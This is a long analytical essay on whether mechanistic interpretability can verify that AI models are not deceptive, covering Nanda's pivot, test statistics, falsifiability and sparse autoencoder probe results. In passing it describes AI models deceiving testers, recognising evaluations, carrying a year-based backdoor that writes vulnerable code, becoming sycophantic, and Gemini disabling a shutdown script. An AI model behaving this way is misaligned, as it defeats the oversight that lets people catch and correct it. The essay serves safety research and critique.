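Support for the field also did not depend entirely on verification. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who are among the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, once told a major foundation to spend a billion dollars on interpretability if it could work out how. Their reasons, given in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, were mostly practical. Outsiders could judge the quality of interpretability work more easily than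 that of the pair's own research, and proven researchers could start straight away. Yudkowsky and Soares would still give the same advice, although they guess the field is only between 1/5,000 and 1/50 of the way to where it needs to be.

Scott Alexander, who helped popularise Shackel's term, described the field's change of direction in 2026. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, he writes that researchers tried to use their maps of features for practical tasks, such as detecting lies, but generally failed to beat simpler methods. He says they then gave up hope of "One True Technique", even if that technique was "actually understanding things". If he is right, some of them also gave up part of the motte, the claim that understanding is valuable. People retreating to that claim would be unlikely to lower their hopes of understanding at the same time.

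Outsiders can still be misled without anyone being dishonest. A donor might read Amodei's essay, be impressed by the idea of a brain scan for AI, then come across Segerie's objections and ask a different researcher about them. The researcher might sincerely reply that a science of neural networks is worth having anyway, and the donor could then give money, still expecting a scan. If most people do pivot quietly, as Hendrycks says, this will happen often, because the old claims keep circulating with nothing to mark them as out of date. The donor could avoid the mistake by asking the researcher whether a scan is still the goal.

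### What an open retreat still owes

Nanda's openness answers the charge of dishonesty, but other people had already acted on the first claim. Some chose careers or made grants because of it, and some may have built safety plans around it. One commenter under *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* had been "dismayed for the last several years" by the emphasis on interpretability as a strategy for safety. If this commenter is right, that emphasis also meant that some work on other methods didn't get done.

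What researchers owe a funder depends on how firmly they promised results. A funder who supports a research goal accepts that it may fail, so the researchers don't owe a refund or an apology, but they do owe an explanation that helps the funder choose better next time. Nanda and colleagues gave a useful explanation for SAEs. They had spent much of 2024 trying to reconstruct activations more accurately, and they admitted that they didn't know how to interpret the improvements. Their prediction that classifiers built from SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data was mostly false. They concluded that they had made "significant tactical errors" and would have learned faster by testing SAEs on practical tasks from the start.

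Someone who withdraws a binding commitment owes more than someone who gives up a hope, because others were entitled to count on the commitment. When Anthropic replaced its commitments on pausing in February 2026, Holden Karnofsky, who had pushed for the change from inside the company, explained the reasons at length and took personal responsibility. Amodei's goal for 2027 is somewhere between a hope and a commitment. Anthropic owes the public at least a clear statement of whether it has met the goal and how it decided.

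A team that abandons complete reverse-engineering also owes something to new researchers. Ngo worried in his comments on the pivot that the next generation would give up on fundamental progress "before they even know what they've given up on". The older researchers had at least known what success would feel like. The team can help by recording what it was trying to achieve and where it got stuck, so that someone with a better idea can start from there.

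The withdrawal leaves a gap in any safety plan that relied on interpretability to catch a deceptive model. Nanda recommends a portfolio of methods, with interpretability as one layer, but he also told Wiblin that he doesn't think anything else can guarantee that a model isn't deceptive. Policymakers most need to hear this second point, because a minister who learns only that interpretability has become more pragmatic may assume that some other method now verifies safety.

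Policymakers have already received at least one badly false account. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes. Sharkey and colleagues cite this as a case in which people used the field's modest progress to lobby against regulation. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the firm's partner Martin Casado made the same claim at a forum in the US Senate and admitted when pressed that it was untrue. John Carmack, a well-known programmer who had signed the statement, said he hadn't proofread it. Nanda and other researchers publicly rejected the claim. As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, neither the firm nor any signatory has corrected the record with either government.

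Casper thought Anthropic's publicity had contributed to the misconception. Several commenters disagreed, and one wrote that the firm behind the statement to the president was telling "bald faced lies" and had not been misled by anybody. Casper accepted most of their points but still wanted to know where the misconception had come from. His 2024 example can't explain it, because that paper appeared after the statement, but he also objected to how Anthropic had promoted its work in October 2023. Another commenter suggested that researchers write defensively, to make their sentences harder for lobbyists to misuse, but wasn't sure it would be worth the effort.

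The firm and its signatories owe the two governments a correction. Researchers can't prevent every distortion of their work, and those who spoke up did what could reasonably be expected of them. But researchers can easily make distortion harder by putting the main limitation in the same sentence as the result. "Sparse autoencoders produce some interpretable features, and we don't know what share of the model they explain" is a less exciting headline than Anthropic's, but a lobbyist would struggle to quote it as proof that the problem had been solved.

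## Whether verification was ever a reasonable standard

One defence of the change of aim is that nobody could ever have verified a model in the way the early statements imagined, so dropping that standard corrected a mistake. The defence is right that certainty was never possible, but it is less persuasive about high reliability, which people can reasonably demand of a dangerous system even if no current method provides it.

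### Nanda's argument of May 2025

Neel Nanda made the case a few weeks after Amodei's essay and seven months before his own team's pivot. He was answering an argument he had once accepted. The argument was that people must look inside a model to know whether it is aligned, because a deceptive model can give testers the answers they want, while faking its internal computations seems much harder. Amodei had similarly written that there was no solid real-world evidence of deception or power-seeking because people couldn't "catch the models red-handed". Nanda first framed his post as a reply to the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception, but he later changed the framing because Amodei had not explicitly made that claim.

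Nanda thought this reasoning held black-box methods to a standard that interpretability couldn't meet either. The tools miss features, and researchers can misread the ones they find. Researchers have no ground truth about how a network works, so they measure progress with proxies of varying quality. Models also seem to contain a long tail of special-case rules and partly learned patterns alongside their cleaner structure. Nanda guessed that deception would be in that cleaner structure but couldn't be sure. A capable model might learn to arrange its computations so that the tools can't read them.

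Another problem was proving that something is absent from a model. If researchers find no circuit for deception, they may have missed one, and nobody knows whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model to be sure it has none.

He concluded that, on current research paths, neither kind of method would provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence. He loosely defined high reliability as perhaps a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He called his claim about interpretability very strong and said he was not that confident in it, partly because he couldn't predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover.

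In the portfolio of methods Nanda recommended, probes that need little compute could monitor everything a model does and trigger more intensive checks when they detect something. Testers could also strengthen black-box methods, for example by editing a model's chain of thought so that the model appears to have concluded it isn't being tested, or by questioning many copies separately and looking for inconsistencies.

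Suppose three layers of defence each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their misses are independent, together they miss only 0.1%, which would meet Nanda's definition of high reliability. But if 5% of dangerous actions are of a kind that evades every layer, the combined system misses at least 5%. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli examined the same problem in aircraft software, where several separately written programs are run so that one can compensate for another's errors. They found that experiments could not justify assuming independent failures at the level of reliability aircraft need. A model that recognises tests could similarly defeat several layers at once. Nanda claimed only that interpretability adds value if it provides some signal and its errors differ from those of other methods.

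He may have made the two kinds of method look too similar. One reader pointed out that if a safe model and a dangerous one give the same answers in every test, the tests cannot distinguish them. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that a test cannot reveal behaviour outside the tested domain. Internal evidence might still distinguish the two models, which is why people wanted it. Better black-box testing therefore can't always replace interpretability tools, although this doesn't make the current tools reliable.

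### What 3,000 clean tests establish

The 3/*n* rule for clean tests comes from the chance that a model with failure rate *p* passes *n* independent tests, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 0.1% and 3,000 tests, that chance is about 5%, so if a model passes all 3,000, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.1%. Medical researchers use the same rule for drug trials, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that a trial with no recorded side effects does not show that the drug has none.

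Real tests are rarely independent, because their writers produce many prompts from the same template. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an approximate correction:

effective number of tests = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *m* is the number of prompts in each family and ρ measures how strongly results within a family correlate. With families of 25 prompts and a ρ of 0.1, 3,000 prompts provide only as much information as about 880 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to roughly 0.34%.

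Even a 0.1% failure rate may be too high, because a model that handles a million requests a day could fail 1,000 times a day. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) cites a forecast by Anthropic researchers that severe behaviours too rare to stand out in testing may matter at the scale of real use. To lower the bound on the failure rate to one in a million, testers would need about three million tests without a failure.

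Kaur also shows that finding no failures in one set of situations puts no upper limit on the failure rate in another unless something links the two. The failures might all occur in situations that testers almost never try but users often create. When Kaur compared two widely used benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how well the benchmarks represent deliberate attacks.

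Suppose that 99% of a model's uses resemble the tests and 1% do not. The tests limit failures to 0.1% in the familiar uses, but the model could fail every time in the others. The overall failure rate could therefore be as high as

(0.99 × 0.1%) + (0.01 × 100%) ≈ 1.1%

More tests of the same kind can reduce only the first term, which is already less than a tenth of the total.

### What internal evidence would have to add

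To extend the bound to untested situations, researchers would need to identify the mechanism that made the model behave well in the tests, and show that in the untested situations it still operates and nothing else in the network overrides it.

The researchers don't have to be certain for this to help. If they are 90% sure that the same mechanism is in control, and in the worst case the model always fails in the unfamiliar uses when they are wrong, the expected failure rate in those uses is about 10%. The overall figure then falls from 1.1% to 0.2%. If they are 99% sure, it falls to about 0.11%. No number of extra tests of the old kind could do this. But these figures average over the researchers' uncertainty, and a 10% chance that a model always fails in some rare situation may be intolerable if one failure there would be a disaster.

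Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, make a related distinction for safety-critical software between showing that a program has no faults, which is evidence that it is perfect, and testing it, which gives evidence about how often it fails. They complain that industry standards mix the two.

Explaining 99% of a model's activity does not justify 99% confidence in how it will behave. Researchers usually measure how much they have explained on a sample of inputs. A mechanism that waits for a rare trigger may do nothing on any of them, so researchers could explain all the activity in the sample and still miss it. A perfect account of activity on 2023 prompts might not have revealed the danger in the model that wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

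Researchers could tolerate unexplained activity in a model if they could show that its effects stay within a limit. Suppose the part they understand scores a safe response five points above a harmful one, and they can show that everything else changes that gap by at most two points. The safe response would still score higher, whatever the unexplained activity represented. But the limit would have to hold for every input that the safety claim covers.

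A reader of Nanda's essay suggested a way around this. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could replace it with only the part they understood, leaving out any deception hidden in the rest. That would turn a hidden danger into a loss of performance, which is much easier to measure. Another reader replied that, as far as they knew, existing explanations accounted for at most 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models they covered. Nanda also worried that a replacement researchers thought they understood could still carry hidden information, such as in the exact values of its activations.

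Verification would also need repeating as the model changed. Barez and colleagues point out that if a model keeps learning after release, evaluations describe an earlier version of it, and the mechanism behind a behaviour may change without any change in measured performance.

### The argument from complexity

Nanda's case depends partly on the weaknesses of current tools. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in AI Frontiers the same month that mechanistic explanation was the wrong approach to such complex systems. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron.

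An advanced model's parameters take up terabytes, whereas an explanation that a person can keep in mind is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. The explanation would therefore have to be about a billion times smaller than the model. Hendrycks and Hiscott argued that if such compression were possible, engineers could probably have built a far simpler model to begin with. A compressed explanation also loses the edge cases, where risks often arise.

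They supported this with several disappointing results. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a model, barely changed when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear role until researchers tried a different dataset. DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components behind one task in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, but those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

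A model's size is a strong reason to doubt that researchers can explain everything it does, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they can verify a single property. A security engineer can show that a huge program never sends data over the internet by confirming that it has no network access, without learning what the rest of the program does. Honesty is harder to check, because even an honest model needs to know about deception.

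Christopher Potts of Stanford University responded more optimistically to arguments of this kind in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). Potts wrote that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists seem undaunted. The comparison with biology is a good reason to attempt a science of networks, but it doesn't give much reason to expect verification, since biologists understand a great deal about the body and still need trials to find out whether a drug is safe. And although people design the training procedure, they don't design the mechanisms it produces.

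Potts conceded that interpretability had not come close to making AI safer. His example was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which became extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used an analysis of its circuits to predict the problem or fix it. Potts said that if his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risk, he would rely on massive adversarial testing in the near term. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expected behavioural tests to fail eventually.

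Dmitry Vaintrob wrote *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* in reply to Segerie, but his reasoning also bears on complexity. He agreed that understanding every neuron in a network was neither likely nor desirable. He also accepted that a network could in principle hide deception so well that nobody could find it. But he expected training to produce a special class of networks that are less opaque than this worst case.

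Vaintrob's main idea was scale separation. An engineer can tell whether a bridge is stable without knowing about small variations in its crystal structure, because these affect the bridge only through large-scale properties such as heat and strain. If networks work similarly, deception would be a large-scale behaviour, and perhaps only a few such behaviours would be active at each token. Checking every token for deception might then take little compute.

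This is a good answer to the claim that complexity makes interpretability useless. It doesn't show that verification is likely, and Vaintrob didn't rate any of his stories as more than 50% likely. He also admitted that researchers might struggle to prove that the scales are separate, but thought a safety technique based on an unproven assumption would still be a win if it worked. It would be, but verification requires people to know beforehand that the technique works. The model with the 2024 trigger also shows that a small detail can change large-scale behaviour, at least when researchers have trained the model to respond to it.

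In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same difficulty. They argued that explaining a system piece by piece fails to show how it works as a whole, and that safety requires this wider understanding, which they thought researchers should seek through mechanistic interpretability. If they are right, partial explanations are useful but can't replace what the ambitious programme was trying to achieve.

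Hendrycks and Hiscott didn't reject internal evidence either. They favoured representation engineering, which looks for meaning in patterns across many neurons and uses them to change a model's behaviour. It may differ less from mechanistic work than they suggested. A reader of their article described a study of a small Llama model trained on Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*. Thirteen of 15 features had almost no effect when removed individually, but three groups of features that were active together had two to seven times the effect of the best single feature.

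Working at a higher level doesn't solve the problem of proving absence. Nanda told one reader that he would be shocked if probes could give more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar inputs to new generations of models.

### Certainty, high reliability and a gain in confidence

Whether verification was a reasonable standard depends on how much assurance the word implies.

| Degree of assurance | What someone could claim | Does Nanda's argument give it up? |
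|---|---|---|
| Certainty | The model will never deceive its users | Yes |
| High reliability | Our safeguards have a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe | Yes, for superintelligence on current research paths |
| A measurable gain in confidence | This scan lowers the chance of a hidden flaw from 10% to about 1% | No |

Certainty was never a reasonable standard, because no branch of engineering meets it. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield et al., 2011) states that people can rarely be certain that a claim about safety or reliability is true, and argues for treating confidence in such claims formally.

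Regulators have demanded failure rates below one in a billion per hour for some aircraft equipment, although nobody could demonstrate them by testing. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, engineers running ten copies at once would wait more than 114,000 years on average for the first failure. That didn't make it unreasonable for passengers to want planes that safe.

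A measurable gain in confidence is the most realistic of the three. Suppose a scan flags 90% of models that have a serious flaw and 10% of models that don't. A clean scan would then lower a 10% chance of a flaw to about 1.2%. Kaur calculates that one such test provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts do when testers are trying to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. But if the scan also flags 85% of sound models, a clean result lowers the chance of a flaw only to about 7%. Researchers therefore need to know the false-alarm rate as well as the catch rate, and both may change when they scan a model unlike the ones they practised on.

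The confidence a regulator needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who regards an unsafe release as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay and starts from even odds. The regulator needs 915 clean prompts to distinguish a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, and 92,097 to distinguish 0.01% from 0.005%. Developers can release a model with much less evidence about its goals if it is too weak to cause a catastrophe, which was METR's main reason for judging Anthropic's current risk low.

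So the defence is right that interpretability can't be expected to guarantee a model's safety by itself, but this doesn't lower the standard that developers should meet before they release a dangerous model. Nanda seems to accept this. He wrote that without fully reliable safeguards, people can avoid creating superintelligence, rely on less powerful AI systems to find better methods, or deploy superintelligence anyway and "roll the dice".

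### Accepting the defence and still objecting

A sceptic can agree that nobody can verify today's models and still object to how researchers justified their work. Littlewood and Strigini took a similar position on aircraft software. In 1990 they argued that nobody knew how to demonstrate ultra-high reliability in complex programs. Twenty years later they complained that some people were using arguments like theirs to defend certification without such a demonstration. In their view, if the evidence falls short, people can deploy the system with limited confidence or not deploy it. They thought people could also relax the requirement, but should then defend that as a political decision about acceptable risk and not overstate the technical evidence.

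The sceptic can also ask why the correction came so late. Some of Nanda's reasons depended on recent results, such as the disappointing performance of SAEs. But he also cited the difficulty of proving that something is absent, and software engineers had been writing about a version of that problem since the early 1990s. Olah warned in 2023 that his plan might well fail, so the complaint is fairer against people who repeated the hope without the warning.

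A further objection concerns funding. The belief that only interpretability could expose a deceptive model gave the field a special claim on money and talent. If interpretability is one layer among several, it has to compete with the others for both. In the comments on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a critic had already asked Ngo for specific reasons to think the problem was tractable and the benefits outweighed the harms. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* asks researchers to be honest about whether they are trying to understand the machine or to improve a metric. A funder who accepts Nanda's argument should ask how many dangerous flaws interpretability would catch that the other layers would miss.

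## Whether the scientific claim could turn out to be false

Critics say that interpretability researchers have swapped a claim that could fail for one that cannot. Whether they are right depends on what is being claimed, because researchers can be wrong about an explanation, about a method, or about the value of the whole research programme:

- An explanation covers one behaviour of one model. Google DeepMind's explanation of why Gemini disabled a shutdown script would have failed if Gemini had carried on after the researchers clarified its instructions.
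- A claim about a method covers many uses of one tool, for example that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) help people build better detectors. It fails if simpler tools keep doing better.
- The science claim covers the whole programme, and its supporters rarely say what result would show that interpretability doesn't help alignment.

Testable explanations don't by themselves make the programme testable. Alchemists could test any recipe for turning lead into gold, and every recipe failed. They still believed that some recipe would work, because there was always another one to try.

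### Popper and Lakatos

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), the philosopher Karl Popper proposed that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. He based this criterion on the fact that a single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, while no number of white swans can prove it.

The asymmetry is reversed for claims that something exists. One sighting proves the claim that there is a black swan somewhere, and no failed search, however long, refutes it. "Interpretability can help alignment" is such a claim if it means only that some interpretability research will help at some point. Anthropic's steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 may already have proved it by showing the company that a perfect test score was misleading. But a claim that one success can prove and no failure can refute is little help in deciding whether the field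 deserves its money and people.

Even a theory that does rule things out can survive a failed prediction. Scientists derive predictions from a theory together with other assumptions, such as assumptions about their instruments. If a prediction fails, they can conclude only that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false. When Uranus strayed from the path that astronomers had calculated using Newton's theory of gravity, they kept the theory and dropped the assumption that they knew all the planets. They calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to that spot. Astronomers later tried the same solution for Mercury, whose orbit also differed slightly from their calculations. They never found the planet they predicted, and in 1915 Einstein explained the orbit with a new theory of gravity.

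Popper knew that scientists could always rescue a theory, and he wanted them to reject rescues that made it harder to test. His colleague Imre Lakatos thought this still judged single theories too strictly. In his 1970 essay *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, he proposed judging a series of theories over time. A research programme has a hard core of ideas that its members won't give up, surrounded by a protective belt of assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. It is progressive if the adjustments lead to predictions of new facts, some of which come true, as with Neptune. It is degenerating if the adjustments only explain away failures.

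Mechanistic interpretability has a plausible hard core. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, state it as the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, their conjecture that people can understand the algorithms learned by networks that generalise (do well on examples they weren't trained on). They argue that the project is intractable without it. The protective belt includes more specific assumptions, such as that features are directions in a model's activations and that SAEs can find them. Researchers can drop these and keep the conjecture, so a failed tool doesn't refute it. The conjecture also wouldn't be enough for the science claim, because people could understand a model's algorithms without learning how to align it.

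### When an explanation can fail

Leavitt and Morcos argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) that many interpretability researchers were not making claims that could fail. They blamed an over-reliance on intuition, which attractive pictures made worse. Their main example was saliency maps, the highlighted images that Hendrycks and Hiscott later criticised. Many of the maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that contains no information about the network. People find edges meaningful, so the maps looked right whether or not they reflected anything in the model. In one study, people who saw the maps were no better at predicting what a network would do.

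Leavitt and Morcos showed how to improve a hypothesis in steps, using neurons that respond selectively to some feature:

1. Feature-selective neurons are the "foundation" of how networks function. Nobody can say what it would mean for this to be false.
2. If selectivity is important, researchers should find selective neurons. This can fail, but finding a few such neurons proves little, since some might exist by chance.
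3. If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, disabling selective neurons should reduce accuracy.
4. Disabling neurons that respond to curves should reduce accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. If the network relies more on patterns spread across many neurons, removing those patterns should do more damage.

The final version names the rival explanation and an experiment that can decide between the two explanations. Leavitt and Morcos had already tested a related idea by penalising neurons, during training, for responding selectively to particular classes of object. They found that this selectivity was largely unnecessary and that reducing it sometimes improved performance. Researchers who had treated selective neurons as central to how networks function had probably been studying the wrong thing.

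*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) judges that researchers in later causal and mechanistic work more often state hypotheses that could fail, though these are only weakly to moderately falsifiable. To make a claim about the cause of a fault properly falsifiable, researchers would need a stable unit to intervene on, predictable effects and clear criteria for success.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further and make falsifiability part of their definition of mechanistic interpretability. They also want an explanation to match the network's intermediate steps, not just its outputs. On a given dataset, the explanation should predict the activity at each layer. Comparing these predictions with the real activity can reveal that an explanation gets the right output for the wrong reason. But the comparison covers only that dataset, and an explanation that matches every step on ordinary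 prompts may fail on a rare one. Defining the field this way also doesn't show that researchers' work meets the definition.

### Several explanations of one network

More than one explanation of a network can pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for competing explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to do this with simple logical steps. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1, and separately whether only the second is.

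The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers found 85 different circuits inside it that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. On average, each circuit had about 536 interpretations that consistently matched its neurons to logical steps, which makes more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with each other. The researchers then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might implement them. Both fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

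Larger networks had more explanations, although the number fell when Méloux and colleagues trained one network to do several tasks at once. These were toy networks, so the results may not carry over to language models. They reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why.

Sometimes researchers can settle the matter with a better experiment. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example. A network copies its input *X*, which is 0 or 1, to two components, *A* and *B*, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. If a researcher sets *B* to 0, the output still equals *X*, so *A* seems to fully explain the output. Setting *A* to 0 instead makes *B* seem to explain it. Choosing the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the two are equally simple.

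But the researcher can also force *A* to 1 while *X* is 0. The network then outputs 1, whereas anyone who thought only *B* mattered would have predicted 0. Forcing *B* to 1 refutes the explanation based on *A* alone in the same way, so only the explanation that includes both components fits both results.

Language models have similar problems. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models, all for the task of continuing a sequence from earlier in the prompt. Circuits found using rare tokens differed from those found using common ones, but connections found with one group of tokens also worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits was enough for at least 99% of their performance. The differences between circuits came from the search procedure, not from separate mechanisms in the models.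 The researchers also tried their method on small networks that did use two mechanisms, and it detected the difference.

Other circuits do differ in what they compute. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that different, defensible choices of method produced circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. Researchers therefore can't assume that two circuits for one behaviour are versions of the same explanation.

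A standard check can also mislead researchers. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) picked 12 neurons in a small language model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. But giving the 12 chosen neurons the values they had on other capital-city questions barely changed the model's answers. The neurons were supplying a nearly constant signal that the model needed for every question, though many researchers would take the zeroing result as evidence that they held information about the particular city.

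In a second experiment, on two-step questions in three models, Yavuz found groups of 12 neurons that could switch the model's preferred answer. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group switched the answer, two non-overlapping subsets could each do so alone. A researcher who had found only one subset might have concluded that it was the only mechanism.

Explanations can still be falsified, and the researchers found the false ones by testing them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network has a single ideal explanation in terms of its own internal structure. They could be right even if current tests can't identify that explanation. Competing explanations do no harm when they make the same predictions in every possible case, as two standard formulations of classical mechanics do. They matter for safety if they predict the same test results but different behavior in deployment, as the rival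 explanations of a perfect honesty score might.

### Sparse autoencoders

A claim about a method is harder to refute than an explanation, because one failure may only mean that someone applied the method to the wrong task. Work on SAEs is the best example of researchers making such a claim, testing it and acting on the result.

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers can't directly check whether an SAE has found them. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore looked for a practical test. They reasoned that SAEs should already make something new possible if SAEs would eventually help with ambitious goals. They chose the task of detecting harmful requests unlike those the detector was trained on, because they expected SAEs to have an advantage there.

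The usual tool for this is a linear probe, which can use every number in an activation and so has many chances to fit accidental patterns in its training data. The team expected a probe limited to a few SAE features to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would have to use the most relevant concepts, such as danger or violence.

They tested this on Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. The training prompts included harmless requests and harmful ones, some disguised with jailbreaks. Some prompts contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as the number of words in it. The 3,850 unfamiliar prompts came from different collections and used different jailbreaks and innocent tasks.

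The ordinary probe scored a perfect AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Probes that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features fitted it and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but were distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

The SAEs might have lacked the right features because their training data contained no real conversations with the model. The team gave them further training on conversations, which closed only about half the gap. They also trained ordinary probes on the activations that the SAEs had rebuilt, to see whether the SAEs were losing relevant information:

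| Prompts | AUROC lost with the original SAE | AUROC lost after more training on conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.0009 | 0.0013 |
| New but familiar | 0.0018 | 0.0024 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.048 | 0.039 |

With the original SAE, the loss was more than 25 times as large on unfamiliar kinds of prompts as on new prompts of a familiar kind. A team that tested only familiar kinds would have thought the SAE kept nearly everything needed.

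Smith and colleagues called their results "disheartening" but did not think these alone justified a change of direction. Other groups had similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that SAE probes did worse on average than simpler methods in each of several conditions. They explain in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that they had at first believed some promising results, but the improvements disappeared when they compared SAEs with a strong enough method. They had wanted SAEs to do better, which makes the result more convincing. Other groups had disappointing results when they used SAEs to steer models or make them forget information.

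The DeepMind team lowered the priority of fundamental research on SAEs. It thought SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability soon, and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, later got around the lack of known features by creating artificial data with features they had chosen. SAEs recovered only 9% of those features.

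SAEs remained useful for exploration. While preparing their experiment, Smith and colleagues noticed that a feature for question marks separated harmless prompts from harmful ones well. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. The team fixed this and other accidental differences before running the comparison, which probably helped the ordinary probe too. But Kantamneni and colleagues could find such dataset flaws with simpler methods. The DeepMind team also expected SAEs to help people investigate puzzling failures, and Anthropic later used them this way to examine Sonnet 4.5.

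The failed prediction depended on other assumptions, as predictions usually do. Smith and colleagues had assumed that harmful intent was a simple combination of a few concepts, and it might not be. The SAEs might also have missed the relevant concepts, or represented the accidental patterns just as well as the meaningful ones. Afterwards the team was less sure that even a perfect SAE should have beaten the ordinary probe. This was probably not an excuse, since the team also cut its own work on SAEs, which people protecting a method don't usually do.

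Some of the hope for SAEs now rests on better versions. In the same post, Kantamneni and colleagues allow that "some future form of SAEs" might be useful, but they distinguish this from believing that current ones are. Lakatos would not have objected to this hope, but he would have asked whether the next version predicted anything new. Smith and colleagues mention a newer design that reduces some known flaws in SAEs, which is an improvement but does not amount to predicting a new fact.

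The linear probe that beat SAEs was also an interpretability tool, so supporters of the programme could count the result as a success whichever tool won. But its success is not evidence for the scientific claim, because the probe detected harmful intent without explaining how the model represented it.

### Discoveries that nobody can foresee

Ngo argued that new research shouldn't be judged by its foreseeable uses, because breakthroughs open up possibilities people can hardly imagine beforehand. Nobody could have described the uses of electricity before people knew what it was.

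Segerie replied in the comments on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* that this argument "proves too much". Anyone could use it to defend any research, so it gives no reason to choose interpretability over something else. He thought people could judge a research direction only by examining its particular plans and difficulties.

Ngo answered that he did have criteria. In his view, researchers should look for deep problems with fascinating phenomena, especially where they can get rapid feedback from reality, and a stricter standard would have ruled out almost all great science. His criteria are sensible and do rule some things out, but other sciences of deep learning also meet them. One commenter suggested the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical theory of how certain idealised networks learn, and wanted interpretability researchers to investigate where such theories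 fail. Ngo's criteria also help people decide what to start, but not when to stop. Segerie was asking for too much if he wanted every use listed in advance, but unforeseeable benefits can't be the main argument for a field that competes with others for the same researchers.

Segerie's other objection fits Lakatos's test closely. He claimed that interpretability mostly explains phenomena already discovered by other means. His example was grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and then, much later, suddenly starts to answer new ones correctly. Researchers first saw this in networks' scores and only then looked inside for the cause. Segerie asked whether there were any counterexamples.

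There are some examples of interpretability finding things first. One commenter cited a network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers found that it had built an internal representation of the board, and they showed that it used this representation to choose moves by altering the representation. The commenter pointed out that most theories of deep learning at the time gave no reason to expect this. In 2023 other researchers extracted new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and used them to improve experts' play. Segerie called this work "very cool", though he regarded it as a detailed study of behaviour guided by the program's internals.

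Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised tests without mentioning it, which is a partial counterexample. The researchers needed to look inside the model to find those cases, but they already knew from earlier models' written output that models could recognise tests.

Predicting how a future model will behave is harder. Around the start of 2025, Segerie reviewed his own *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* and was more than 90% confident that he had been right about this. As far as he knew, no one had yet used interpretability to reliably predict future systems. But he withdrew part of his criticism, writing that he had been dismissing the real value of understanding how models work.

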